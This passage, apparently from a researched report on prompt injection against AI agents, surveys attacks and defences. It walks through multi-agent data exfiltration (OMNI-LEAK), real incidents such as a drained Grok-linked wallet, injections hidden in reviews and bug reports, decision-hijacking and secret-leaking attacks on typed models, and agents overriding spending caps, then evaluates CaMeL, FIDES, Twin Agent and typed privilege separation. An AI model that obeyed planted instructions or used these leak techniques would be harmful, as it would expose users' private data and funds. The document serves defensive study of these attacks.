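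The attacker couldn't access the private table but could write to the public one, and hid an instruction there. The theft began when a user with full access asked a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the hidden instruction, collected the social security numbers from the private table and sent the orchestrator a request to email them to the attacker. The orchestrator forwarded the request to the notification agent, which sent the email. Neither agent could both query the database and send emails, so the lethal trifecta was complete only when they worked together.

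Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, with ten attacks and three sizes of database. In half the trials, the attacker knew the names of the private table and its columns.

| Model | Average number of user queries per leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one set-up, no leaks in five |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks |

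Claude Sonnet 4 did, however, leak the numbers about once in 78 to 500 queries in a variant without the notification agent, where the attack had to copy them into the public table. Hiding the table's details from the attacker made leaks two to three times rarer for GPT-4.1 but made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether data leaked depended more on the model that read the untrusted text than on the orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, a leak took 6 to 16 queries. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the hidden instruction in its answer, so the orchestrator never received the suspicious wording. With the roles reversed, four of six set-ups never leaked, and the other two took 84 and 250 queries. A company that can afford only one highly resistant model should probably use it where outside text enters the system.

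Naik and colleagues warn that even one leak in 500 queries could expose a company of 100 people within five days. This assumes that each person makes one query a day and that the planted text comes up as often as in the tests. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better, so current rates are probably lower. The attack can still work wherever one agent trusts another's summary of outside text.

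### Attempts and losses in 2026

Most evidence of real attacks is of attempts. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for hostile instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Many of the instructions it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and their writers seemed mostly to be experimenting. The number classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search could have missed more sophisticated attacks, because it began with familiar phrases and the archive omits most social media.

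Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one page for every 100,000 addresses. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. In tests on 13 models, smaller models that received the page as plain text followed up to 8% of the instructions.

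Some of the instructions come from established companies. Alibaba Cloud sent prompts to AI agents to try to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions, as part of its anti-abuse measures. It has said it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

Criminals have begun to sell tools for such attacks. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools, sold by subscription from around $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. An invitation can reach a victim's calendar, and so their agent, without the victim accepting it. Proofpoint found people developing and advertising these tools, but didn't establish that the tools work. It notes that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers, and suggests that criminals have had little reason to switch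 to it while deceiving people remains so effective.

Confirmed losses are much rarer. In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency worth $150,000 to $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that a message in Morse code caused Grok and a second agent, Bankrbot, to make the transfer. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had first given the wallet a digital token that helped unlock its transfer tools. Bankr's founder said that 80% of the money had been returned.

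Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that an attacker used a compromised publishing credential to release an altered version of its software, which remained available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking users. Cline says the release contained no malicious code, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute some.

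### Are excessive permissions the real fault?

Both cases support the objection that the fault lies in excessive permissions, not in language. Cline's agent needed to sort issues but could also run commands. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that limits had not stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, so recovering the money depended on negotiations afterwards. With narrower permissions, the same messages might have caused only a mislabelled issue and a refused payment.

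The objection can be tested by imagining an ordinary API client with the same permissions. Suppose Cline had sorted issues with a keyword-matching script that could also run commands and write files. The hostile title would at worst have received the wrong label, because the script doesn't treat titles as requests. A careless developer might have inserted the title into a command line, but that mistake is well known and has a known fix. However, someone who stole the script's credentials could do as much damage as with the agent's. Permissions therefore determine how much damage is possible, and the open-ended interface lets anyone who can write an issue title cause that damage.

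The objection applies best to the shared database account. A fixed reporting program using the same account would also expose other people's records if its developer forgot a check. Making the database apply each user's own permissions would fix both the program and the agent.

OMNI-LEAK is harder to attribute to excessive permissions, because the user was entitled to read the social security numbers and the notification agent was supposed to send emails. Answering a question about Mark's department requires neither reading those numbers nor sending an email, but limiting permissions to what is required would mean setting them anew for each request, and something would have to work out from free text which ones to grant. The developer of a fixed-function endpoint knows which permissions it needs when writing the code.

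A limit also has to be one the agent can't change. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed their users' policies to lift spending caps. An API client, by contrast, can lift a cap only if its code includes that step.

Removing unnecessary permissions is still the obvious first step, since it reduces the damage from all three causes. But an agent that handles refunds needs permission to pay them, and someone who hijacks the agent can use that permission.

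## What changes when inputs and outputs are restricted to fixed types

If an agent's open-ended interface causes these risks, restricting part of it should remove some of them. Several recent designs test this by letting a model read whatever outsiders write but pass on only a number, a yes or no, an item from a list, or a very short note. These designs almost eliminate injected commands, but false data and leaks mostly remain.

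### The dual-LLM pattern

Most of these designs build on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It splits an agent into a privileged model, which calls tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but can't call tools. Engineers call this kind of split privilege separation, and operating systems used it long before agents existed.

The quarantined model stores its results in opaque variables. The privileged model can tell the software where to send a variable but can't read its contents. This lets an email assistant summarise a hostile message safely. The quarantined model writes the summary, the software shows it to the user, and no instruction from the message reaches a model that can act.

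The pattern fails when the next action depends on the content of the untrusted text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on fixing 232 software bugs. When the half of the agent that read the bug reports could send nothing back, the agent fixed none of the bugs.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax the rule slightly. They let the quarantined model send the privileged model four types of value:

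- whole numbers
- decimals
- yes or no
- an item from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The instruction "Forward these emails" doesn't fit any of the permitted types, so it can't get through. An agent can send several values together, but the developer has to keep any series of them short, because a long series of numbers could encode a sentence letter by letter.

A structured format gives less protection than fixed types if its fields can hold free text. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), one agent reads untrusted content and passes a second agent a summary in JSON, a standard format with named fields. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The paper argues that the format kept this content from being actionable, but warns that the defence would weaken if attackers found instructions that work from inside a field.

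### A shopping agent that never reads a review

Jacob and colleagues' first example is an agent that buys products in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million items. Anyone can write a review there, so a rival seller can attack the agent through one. A purchase works as follows:

1. The user asks for a bundle of crackers, cheese and spicy beef, and the agent searches the store.
2. The agent opens a product page. One review ends with an alert in capital letters, stating that the product is a banned substance and that the agent must leave the page immediately.
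3. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is.
4. The software takes the median of each set of scores and gives both medians to the privileged model, along with the number of reviews.
5. The privileged model reads the rest of the page, then buys the product or keeps looking.

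Suppose four honest reviews score 9, 8, 8 and 7 for support, and the hostile one causes the quarantined model to return 0. The median is 8 with or without the hostile score. An attacker would need about as many hostile reviews as there are honest ones to move the median much.

The researchers built two more agents in the same way. One arranges meetings by email and has access to its user's calendar. Its quarantined model reduces the other person's emails to a list of one-hour slots. The other fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category from a list of 52, an estimate of the size of the fix, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another model uses these values to write three plans for a fix, and a quarantined judge with access to the report returns the number of the best plan.

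| Task | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary → typed | Attack success, ordinary → typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging a meeting | GPT-4o | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Fixing a bug | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45% | 98.9% → 0% |

The attack success rates for the ordinary agents come from one simple attack per task, so they are weak evidence about newer models. The zero rates for the type-restricted agents are more likely to hold for newer models because the design keeps the attacker's words from reaching the model that acts. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well that model resists them.

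The loss of usefulness varied greatly between tasks. The agent handling meeting times lost nothing, because a meeting time fits perfectly into a list of slots. A bug report explains in ordinary language what went wrong and what should have happened instead, so an agent that received only categories and line numbers fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues expect stronger models to recover some of that loss.

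The shopping result is only partly reassuring, because the test can't measure what a shopper loses when the agent can't learn from a review that a jacket runs small. WebShop scores a purchase by how well it matches the user's request, and its store had no reviews, so the researchers generated them.

### What a false value can still do

Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model. The quarantined model is as easy to hijack as any other, so an attacker may be able to choose every value it returns. In the bug-fixing test, the attacker's goal was to create a new file with a particular name, which cannot be requested using only categories and line numbers. A subtler attacker could make the quarantined model report a security check as the source of the bug and give its line numbers. The privileged model would then examine working code as if it were faulty, and might weaken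 it.

Fixed types would only partly stop the earlier attack on the order agent, in which a delivery note falsely states that a laptop arrived broken and that the customer has moved. The quarantined model could return "damaged: yes", which is a permitted value, and the shop would send a replacement. The new address is free text, so the privileged model would never read it. But if the developer had allowed addresses to be passed in an opaque variable, the software would copy the attacker's address onto the parcel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent obeys no outside instruction.

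The shop can avoid this by taking addresses only from the customer's account and checking the damage claim some other way. An ordinary returns form needs the same checks, since a customer can falsely tick "damaged" there too.

### Twin Agent and the length of a hint

Hu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the typed design, restrict the length of a message instead of its type. In Twin Agent, published in July 2026, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted text and a Safe Agent uses the tools. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a free-text hint, usually of at most 100 characters.

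Their argument is about information budgets:

1. To override a strong model's task, an attacker needs a long, persuasive message.
2. To choose its next useful step, the Safe Agent usually needs only a small fact, such as the name of a function.
3. A limit between these two amounts should therefore block most attacks and allow most work.

The Explore Agent can see everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it can keep its message short by sending only what the Safe Agent is missing. At 1.3 bits per character, the rate for ordinary English, a 100-character hint carries about 130 bits, while the two scores for a product review carry at most 6.9 bits.

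| Test | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary → Twin | Attack success, ordinary → Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97% → 0% |
| AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tools) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (customer records and finance) | GPT-5.2 | 95% → 95% | 10% → 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

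On AgentDojo, CaMeL, a defence that plans its steps before reading untrusted data, completed 30.9% of tasks. Twin Agent also avoided the loss that typed values caused in bug fixing. The two tests used different selections of bugs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a hundred characters can hold a quoted error message, which a category can't.

Although the AgentDojo average includes gains in three of the four task groups, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in the fourth, which uses the messaging app Slack.

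When the researchers raised the limit from 50 to 200 characters, the agent fixed more bugs and attacks on it also succeeded more often, as expected from the information-budget argument. They measured usefulness on only 20 bugs and security with ten optimised attacks per goal, so the trend is more informative than the results at any particular limit.

### Do short injections fail?

Twin Agent's security depends on the assumption that no short injection can both get past the detector that screens every hint and persuade the Safe Agent. Hu and colleagues tested this with an adaptive attack, in which a program with access to the detector's full instructions refined each of 20 short hints over 100 rounds. The researchers then hid one of these hints in each bug report, along with a request that the Explore Agent copy it word for word.

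The Explore Agent copied the hint every time. When the researchers gave the hints directly to the Safe Agent and looked only at its next action, none succeeded. But over complete tasks, the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. The detector had let a hint through at least once in 57 cases, so the attack succeeded in about a fifth of those.

One of the successful hints contained no command, only a false claim that a file had failed to load because a certain string was missing from the end. The Safe Agent looked for the file, investigated, and eventually added the string. This is a problem for a defence that relies on length, because a lie can be much shorter than an argument for disobeying instructions.

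Hu and colleagues reran each of the 11 defense failures five times, and the attack succeeded in none of the 55 reruns. They conclude that the failures were random, which seems plausible, but at a 4.7% chance per run, 55 runs would produce no successes about 7% of the time. A project that accepts bug reports from anyone would still be at risk from random failures. If attempts were independent, an attacker who filed 15 reports would have about an even chance of at least one success.

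The limit also applies to each hint separately, so over 20 steps the Explore Agent could send 2,000 characters, enough to deliver a long injection in parts. The researchers did not optimise an attack over several turns because of the cost, so this remains the most important untested case. They acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee.

### Jev, a model that returns only typed answers

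In the designs above, typed or short messages protect a second model that takes actions. In a newer kind of product, the typed answer is itself the decision. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, in September 2026 and calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains that Jev never generates text. A developer gives it some material and a question, and it returns an answer with probabilities. According to *TypedBench* (2026), the answer can be one of up to 255 named options, a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, or the probability of a yes.

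*Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had released similar products by mid-November. Developers use these models to route requests, screen content and decide whether an agent may take an action.

*Hidden Risks of Jev*, published in October, tested whether an outsider could change these decisions. In one task, Jev sent customer messages to the billing, technical or delivery team. In the others, it judged whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription and how serious a reported fault was. Each task had 200 cases, and Jev answered all of them correctly when there was no attack. The researchers then added text to each case to push Jev towards a chosen wrong answer.

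The success of familiar injections varied widely by task. Text formatted to look like a system message changed 93.5% of the routing decisions but none of the cancellation decisions. Two attacks designed for Jev worked in 97% to 100% of cases on every task. The first described the existing information as out of date and added new circumstances that supported the attacker's answer. The second used a single fixed passage optimised on a different model.

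The researchers also tested NanoJev, a small imitation that they could train themselves. TypeSafe did not make it, and it performs much worse than the official service, so its results can't substitute for results from that service.

| Test | Official Jev | NanoJev |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored attacks on routing | 100% succeeded | 62–74% succeeded |
| Tailored attacks on cancellation | 100% succeeded | 100% succeeded |
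| Tailored attacks on severity | 97% succeeded | 97–100% succeeded |
| Private attribute, from answers alone | 100% correct | no inference possible |
| Private attribute, with probabilities | 100% correct | 44–73% correct |
| Membership in the training data | not tested | AUC 0.55–0.75 |

### How much the attacks on Jev prove

The 100% result for cancellation needs a caveat because the added text read like a customer's message asking to cancel, and Jev was asked whether the customer wanted to cancel. A human clerk who read it would also have answered yes. The attack matters if someone other than the account holder can add the text, but then the fault is partly in the application, because it doesn't show Jev who wrote each part of the input.

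Using the official service, Wu and Lim (2026) found almost the opposite in *Decision Hijacking*. They gave Jev 510 cases in which an agent had just received a tool result containing a malicious request. Jev had to choose the next action from three options, one of which was the attacker's, and it chose the attacker's in nine cases (1.8%). Adding an order to ignore all previous instructions reduced this to zero. When the attacker could see Jev's probabilities and try 24 further versions of the text, the attack's success rate rose to 3.5%.

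The difference probably lies in what the attacker's text had to achieve. In Wu and Lim's cases, the user's request stayed in a separate field, and the attacker wanted Jev to choose a tool unrelated to it. In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, the false text was direct evidence for the wrong answer. An exploratory analysis by Wu and Lim supports this explanation. The adaptive attack succeeded in only one of the 468 cases where Jev had a clear initial preference and the hostile text was a small part of a longer result. The other 17 or so successes came from the remaining 42 cases, where the decision was close or the attacker had written most of the text.

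Developers can therefore expect a typed model to resist commands unrelated to its task fairly well, but to be fooled much more easily by false information that is relevant to the task.

### Correct answers, wrong actions

Even a correct typed answer can cause harm if the surrounding code misuses it. Li and colleagues examined 523 applications built on Jev and similar models and collected 1,359 vulnerabilities. In one home automation tool, a user asks to lock the front door, and the model correctly picks the option described as turning something off or locking it. The code then translates "turn off" into "unlock" and unlocks the door.

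In another application, the model's provider rejected a request and returned no judgement. The code displayed a warning but still issued an approval, so an agent could delete a research draft without the user's confirmation. Li and colleagues found 78 vulnerabilities in which an application failed open like this, and 172 in which it only partly enforced its own policy.

Most of these are ordinary software bugs, and developers had begun work on 80% of the vulnerabilities. Restricting inputs and outputs to fixed types thus moves some of the risk from the model to code, where it is easier to fix.

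### Blocking commands and blocking leaks

A typed value can't carry a new command. If a model can return only "billing", "technical" or "delivery", a customer can't use it to request a bank transfer. This supports the claim that openness causes prompt injection, since attacks that rely on a new command fail when the model has no way to pass one on.

A value restricted to a fixed type can still be false, because the model that chose it read the attacker's text. The harm depends on what the software does with each value, but the developer knows the worst outcome in advance because the list of outcomes is fixed.

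A typed value can also leak secrets. A design can fully block commands by restricting what reaches the model with the tools, yet still leak secrets if the model has access to them when it produces an answer that an outsider can observe.

*Hidden Risks of Jev* demonstrates this with the routing task. Alongside each customer message, the application gave Jev a private record containing a detail such as heart disease. The attacker wrote a message asking for the billing team if the customer had heart disease and the technical team if not, then sent a second message with the teams swapped. If Jev's choice of team also swapped, the attacker accepted the inference about whether the customer had heart disease.

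On the official service, this revealed gender, age group, heart disease and ethnicity correctly in every case, although the attacker saw only which team received the message. Each yes-or-no detail took two messages to extract, and ethnicity, with three possible values, took six. NanoJev's answers alone revealed nothing, probably because it was too weak to follow the condition. An attacker who also saw its probabilities could guess gender correctly 73% of the time, but heart disease only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

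The agent that arranges meetings has a milder leak of the same kind. Someone who declined every proposed time could work out which hours the user had free. Jacob and colleagues would not have counted this as a successful attack, because they counted only those in which a marker phrase from the calendar's event descriptions appeared in an email.

Secrets can leak even if no attacker sets up a condition. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) examined models that had a PIN in their context. It kept only outputs that contained neither the PIN nor anything close to it, but the likelihoods of these outputs, taken together, still identified the PIN.

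### Membership and interval questions

The other privacy results for Jev are weaker. The researchers tested whether an attack could identify records from the model's training data, but only on NanoJev, since they didn't know what TypeSafe had trained Jev on. On the cancellation task, the attack caught 22.4% of training records while wrongly flagging 5% of others. On the other two tasks it caught 3.7% and 1.9%, fewer than random guessing would. The attacks on document stores described earlier did far better, even at a lower false-positive rate.

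In the interval test, which used the official service, the researchers asked Jev whether a figure, such as the number of people with a disease in some country, was above one value and then another, until they had a narrow range. This is the same method that finds a salary by halving. They recovered all ten facts they tried, which GPT-6 had refused to state directly.

Those ten facts came from public sources and concerned whole groups of people, so no individual's private record leaked. But the result shows that a refusal to discuss a subject may not hold when the interface changes. An attacker can ask whether a number is too high without requesting the number itself.

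### How fast a 255-item list leaks

One choice from 255 options carries at most log₂(255), or 7.99 bits, about the same as one character of stored text. A sixteen-digit card number takes up to 53.2 bits. If every answer carried its maximum, seven answers would be enough to convey the card number (53.2 / 7.99, rounded up).

An attacker could use a simpler code that takes eight answers. The list can hold all hundred pairs of digits from 00 to 99, so the attacker can ask for the option that matches the first two digits, then the next two, and so on. Nobody has shown that Jev would follow such a rule reliably over so many options, but its perfect score with simple conditions is a reason to assume that it might.

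| Permitted answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for a card number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 54 |
| Three support teams | 1.58 | 34 |
| Five order statuses | 2.32 | 23 |
| A list of 255 items | 7.99 | 7 |

An attacker would need 663 answers from the list to match the 5,300-bit ceiling of a 300-token reply. Software can ask 663 questions very quickly, but a limit on questions per user would slow this leak considerably.

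Returning probabilities lets each answer carry more information. Wu and Lim's records give them in steps of 0.01, so a yes-or-no question can have 101 different results, which carry up to 6.7 bits instead of one. An application that needs only the decision can hide the probabilities without losing anything, but the routing attack on the official service didn't need them.

A fixed type alone may not limit a leak at all. A card number is a whole number, so a field that accepts any whole number can return it in a single answer. The developer also has to restrict the range, as with the 0-to-10 review scores.

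These counts apply only when the model can see the card number, so they don't apply to the order API, which looks up only a status. The most reliable remedy is therefore to keep secrets out of the model's context window. A model that routes support messages needs the message and perhaps the product, but not a medical record. Li and colleagues recommend deciding what to leave out separately for each question, and admit that removing information can make the answers worse.

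### What each design gives up

| Design | What the acting model or code receives | Measured cost | Work it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM pattern with nothing sent back | nothing from the untrusted text | no bugs fixed | choosing an action based on the text |
| Typed values | numbers, yes or no, listed items | a third fewer bugs fixed | acting on details the developer didn't foresee |
| Twin Agent | 100 to 200 characters per step | a quarter fewer Slack tasks, about double the running cost for bug fixing | using a long passage in one step |
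| Jev and similar models | a typed answer and probabilities | no direct comparison with a full agent | writing a reply, a query or an explanation |

Typed designs also need more work from developers. Jacob and colleagues tried many sets of fields before finding one that suited bug fixing, and a new task needs a new set. Much of Twin Agent's appeal is that it needs little of this work.

A narrow model can be the better tool when a task only requires choosing from a list. *Hidden Risks of Jev* cites a comparison in which Jev came close to GPT-6's accuracy at judging answers for 0.36% of the cost. A company that uses Jev to sort mail gives up nothing, because sorting mail doesn't require writing text.

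Strict rules can also interrupt work that people want to automate. One developer in Li and colleagues' study had built a gate that checks scripts before an agent runs them, but another program could still swap the script after the check. Requiring a person to approve each script would have prevented this, but the developer rejected that requirement because it would have stopped the automated work that the gate was meant to protect.

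The order agent could use typed values for most of its messages. The quarantined model would return an order number and a request from a list, such as "where is it", "arrived damaged" or "refund". A customer who has lost the order number and remembers only that they bought a blue scarf is harder to serve. The shop could add fields for colour and product type, and the agent would find the order. But it would still fail a customer who remembers only that the parcel was due before a wedding, unless the developer had anticipated that too or had included an "other" option that passes the message to a person.

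## How permissions and data-flow rules limit an agent that keeps free text

A shop can also let its agent read and write any text, and use ordinary code to limit what the agent does with it. The code tracks where data came from and blocks certain combinations of source, action and recipient, without trying to recognise attacks.

### Two labels on every piece of data

The most thorough of these methods is information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning set out for ordinary programs in 1976. Each piece of data carries two labels, one marking it as trusted or untrusted and the other as secret or public. Anything the agent derives from several pieces takes the most restrictive label of each kind. A reply based on a trusted database row and an untrusted delivery note is untrusted, and a summary of one public and one secret document is secret.

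Data is usually secret from some people and not others, so the second label can be a list of permitted readers. If Anna and the shop's staff may read Anna's address, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's, then only the staff may read a text that draws on both.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two rules that software can check before each tool call:

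- An action with consequences, such as a refund, needs a trusted origin.
- Data may go only to people on its list of readers.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let some tools that send data run if they satisfy either rule. With that policy, suppose Anna asks the order agent why her parcel is late and wants a summary by email:

1. The software labels Anna's request as trusted.
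2. The agent looks up her order. The row comes from the shop's own database, so it is trusted, but only Anna and the staff may read it.
3. The agent reads the delivery note. An outsider wrote it, so the note is untrusted, and so is everything the model writes from then on.
4. The note tells the agent to find Ben's address and email it to an outside account, and the model obeys. The software allows the lookup, because reading a row changes nothing. But now only the staff may read what the model writes.
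5. The model requests the email, and the software blocks it. The request has an untrusted origin, and the recipient isn't a permitted reader.

If the note had been honest, the agent would have skipped the fourth step. The email to Anna would then have satisfied the second rule, because she is allowed to read everything in it. The software would still have blocked a refund, because the agent had read untrusted text.

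These designs treat the user as trustworthy, but a shop can't assume its customers are. The list of readers protects Ben's address even if Anna is the attacker, but a trusted label on her message could let her persuade the agent to give her a refund. The shop would have to treat customers' messages as untrusted wherever money is involved.

### Permissions that fall after reading

In this example, the agent can no longer pay refunds as soon as it reads one delivery note. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) connects this rule to a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to the integrity level of that data and can't authorise anything above it.

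The rule is easy to enforce, because the software only has to keep track of the least trusted source the agent has read. However, it can prevent an agent from completing most of its tasks. Costa and colleagues tested the rule on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, Slack, travel and banking tasks. A GPT-4o agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks without the rule and 20% with it.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is designed to avoid this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which separates a privileged model from a quarantined one.

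Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that CaMeL fixes in the original pattern. Under that pattern, an attacker can still corrupt the details of an action, for instance by changing Bob's address in the meeting notes before an assistant sends Bob a document.

CaMeL would handle Anna's request as follows:

1. The privileged model sees her request and a description of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, such as the one below.
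2. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their tags, so `reason` is as untrusted as `note`.
3. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the shop's policy. The recipient's address comes from the shop's database, so the email can go out. If the program had taken the address from the note, the interpreter would have stopped and asked someone to approve it.

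```
order = get_order(48120077)
note = get_delivery_note(order)
reason = ask_quarantined_model("Why is this parcel late?", note)
send_email(to=order.customer_email, body=reason)
```

A hostile note can put a lie in the email, but it can't make the agent look up Ben's address because no line in the program does that.

### What CaMeL costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

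Later tests found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded. But when there was no attack, CaMeL finished only 29 of the 97 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands found that much of the loss came from the policy. On the banking tasks, CaMeL with GPT-5.2 completed 66.7% with policy checks off and 37.5% with them on.

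Planning in advance also lowers task completion, even without a policy. The privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave CaMeL no policy and tested it on multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models will probably narrow this part of the gap, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

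### Leaks that labels miss

Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated two side channels in their own system, CaMeL. In the first, a secret affects an action indirectly. For example, if a program opens a public web page once for each unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the bills without receiving any secret data. In the second, the attacker causes an error that depends on a secret, and an outsider can learn about the secret by seeing whether the program stopped. They also discuss a timing leak, which CaMeL mitigates.

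CaMeL labels a variable as secret when code that depends on a secret changes it. Garby and colleagues found that a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. In their example, a variable keeps its original value only if an account balance is above a threshold. Because nothing has changed the variable, it keeps its public label, and the program can send an email that depends on it.

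The other leak comes from the loop that reruns a failed program, which CaMeL's label tracking doesn't cover. Each attempt reveals one bit of information, whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret. To exploit either leak, an outsider would first have to get suitable code into the plan, which CaMeL bases only on the user's request. The leaks are therefore weaknesses in the guarantee more than ready-made attacks.

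Connecting several protected agents creates a more practical problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three CaMeL agents together and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent never read it, but its program pasted the summary, including the instruction, into a message to the notification agent. That agent treated the message as a trusted request from its user and also emailed the data to the attacker.

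The proposed remedy passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's result. In 949 attacked cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the remedy. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

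### FIDES and its successors

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the planning model proceed one step at a time and hides a tool result only if showing it would lower the model's permissions. The model can pass the hidden text to another tool unread, send a question about it to a quarantined model, or read the text itself, which lowers its permissions.

FIDES can also base decisions on how much information an answer holds. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an action, because an attacker controls only one bit, but exclude a free-text answer from the same email.

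| AgentDojo tasks (GPT-4o) | No rules | Permissions fall after reading | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against either design when rules were applied. FIDES did worse on travel because many of those tools could run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled hidden results. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop leaks through an agent's choices, so an outsider who can see which tools it calls, and in what order, may still learn something.

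Microsoft's 2026 successor, Prudentia, gives the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. Kolluri and colleagues measured how often a person would have to approve an action. Their baseline agent has no labels and, like many commercial agents, requires approval before every action with consequences.

| Agent (o3-mini) | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks finished with no approval |
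|---|---|---|
| No labels | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, for similar completion rates. Prudentia needed fewer partly because it lets users vouch for data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions, but a careless declaration then allows all ten.

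Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, has a stronger guarantee. It rehearses its plan in an artificial environment before it sees real data, and a machine-checked proof shows that its interpreter doesn't let secrets influence public results, apart from what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. With all checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate. There were only 16 tasks, so the completion rate is uncertain by almost 20 percentage points either way. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. Randori addresses the leaks in CaMeL better than Prudentia does, though the evidence for Prudentia is broader.

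About two-thirds of the attacks in the AgentDojo test needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so a fixed plan blocks them without any labels. A score near 100% may therefore be weak evidence about the labels.

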